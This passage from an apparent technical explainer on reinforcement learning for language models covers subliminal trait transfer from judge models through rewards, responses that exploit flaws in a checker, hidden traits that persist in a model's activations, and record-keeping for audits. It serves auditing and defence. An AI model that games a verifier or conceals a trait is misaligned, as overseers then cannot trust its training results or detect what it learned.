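$$\Delta B\approx\eta\sum_i A_i\,k_i$$

where $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $i$ and $k_i$ is how much that rollout's log-probability rises when the weights move in the direction that increases $B$. The trait passes if the judge happens to give higher scores to rollouts with a positive $k_i$.

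The preference moved in the judge's direction in 17 of 48 combinations of student, judge, text type and animal pair. The effects were small. For a typical effect, the ratio of the two names' probabilities differed by about 7% between the paired runs, and the animals that students named often didn't change. Removing only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges eliminated the transfer. Kim and Choi detected no transfer with judges from the other model family. They also report that judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers could affect the student's answers.

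When a model learns from scores on its own rollouts, a judge's trait can reach it only through those scores. Scores carry less information than text from another model, since fine-tuning on that text trains the model to copy the other model's choice of every token. The experiments are too different to compare the sizes of the effects. The judge and the policy in a self-rewarding loop share a base model, so the condition for transfer is met there too.

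### Keeping records that others can inspect

Training with an explicit reward requires a number for every rollout, including the failures, and the training code can easily save that number beside the text. A filter only needs to pass on the rollouts it accepts, and the rejected ones are often not saved. If only the three correct solutions from the eight-rollout example remain, an auditor cannot calculate the pass rate of 3/8 or check whether the filter wrongly rejected a solution or favoured short ones.

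This advantage of explicit rewards depends on what the developers store. It is hard to check a score of 7 without the judge's instructions and written assessment, or a vote reward without the vote counts. A preference pair leaves out the responses that ranked between the best and the worst. If developers save a filter's rejects and the reason for each decision, the filter can be as easy to audit as a reward.

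*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that even a complete training log, with every prompt, response, verdict, probability and gradient, cannot reveal which accepted responses are wrong. Suppose a checker accepts 100 responses. The verdicts are the same whether all 100 are right or 20 of them exploit a flaw in the checker, so the training run and its log are the same too. Finding the flaw requires a judgement from outside the training loop.

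An auditor can estimate the error rate among accepted responses by checking a random sample. If people check 200 accepted responses and find 10 wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. An auditor can estimate the share of rejections that were wrong the same way, but only if somebody kept the rejected responses. In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues recommend evaluating the accuracy of the feedback separately from the policy's ability and the quality of its training tasks.

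For either kind of signal, a useful record contains:

- the full text of every rollout, accepted or not
- the prompt that produced it and the prompt used in training, including system prompts and hints
- the checkpoint and sampling settings behind it
- the extracted answer, the vote counts or the judge's full assessment, and the version of the judge or checker
- the decision to keep or reject it, or the advantage it received
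- saved checkpoints from before, during and after the run

Keeping a record of the rollouts takes little space. A run with 256 prompts per step, 16 rollouts per prompt and 1,000 tokens per rollout produces about 16 megabytes of text per step, or roughly 5 gigabytes over 300 steps. Researchers can also use the record to rescore old rollouts with a new judge and see where the new scores differ from the original ones.

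Hidden traits are the hardest to detect because people could not find them even in data they knew contained them. Evaluators should therefore run the same tests on the trained model itself and on the starting model, covering behaviour unrelated to the training task and using different system prompts. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, their tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls entirely, but the models' internal activity still showed the trait on every test prompt.
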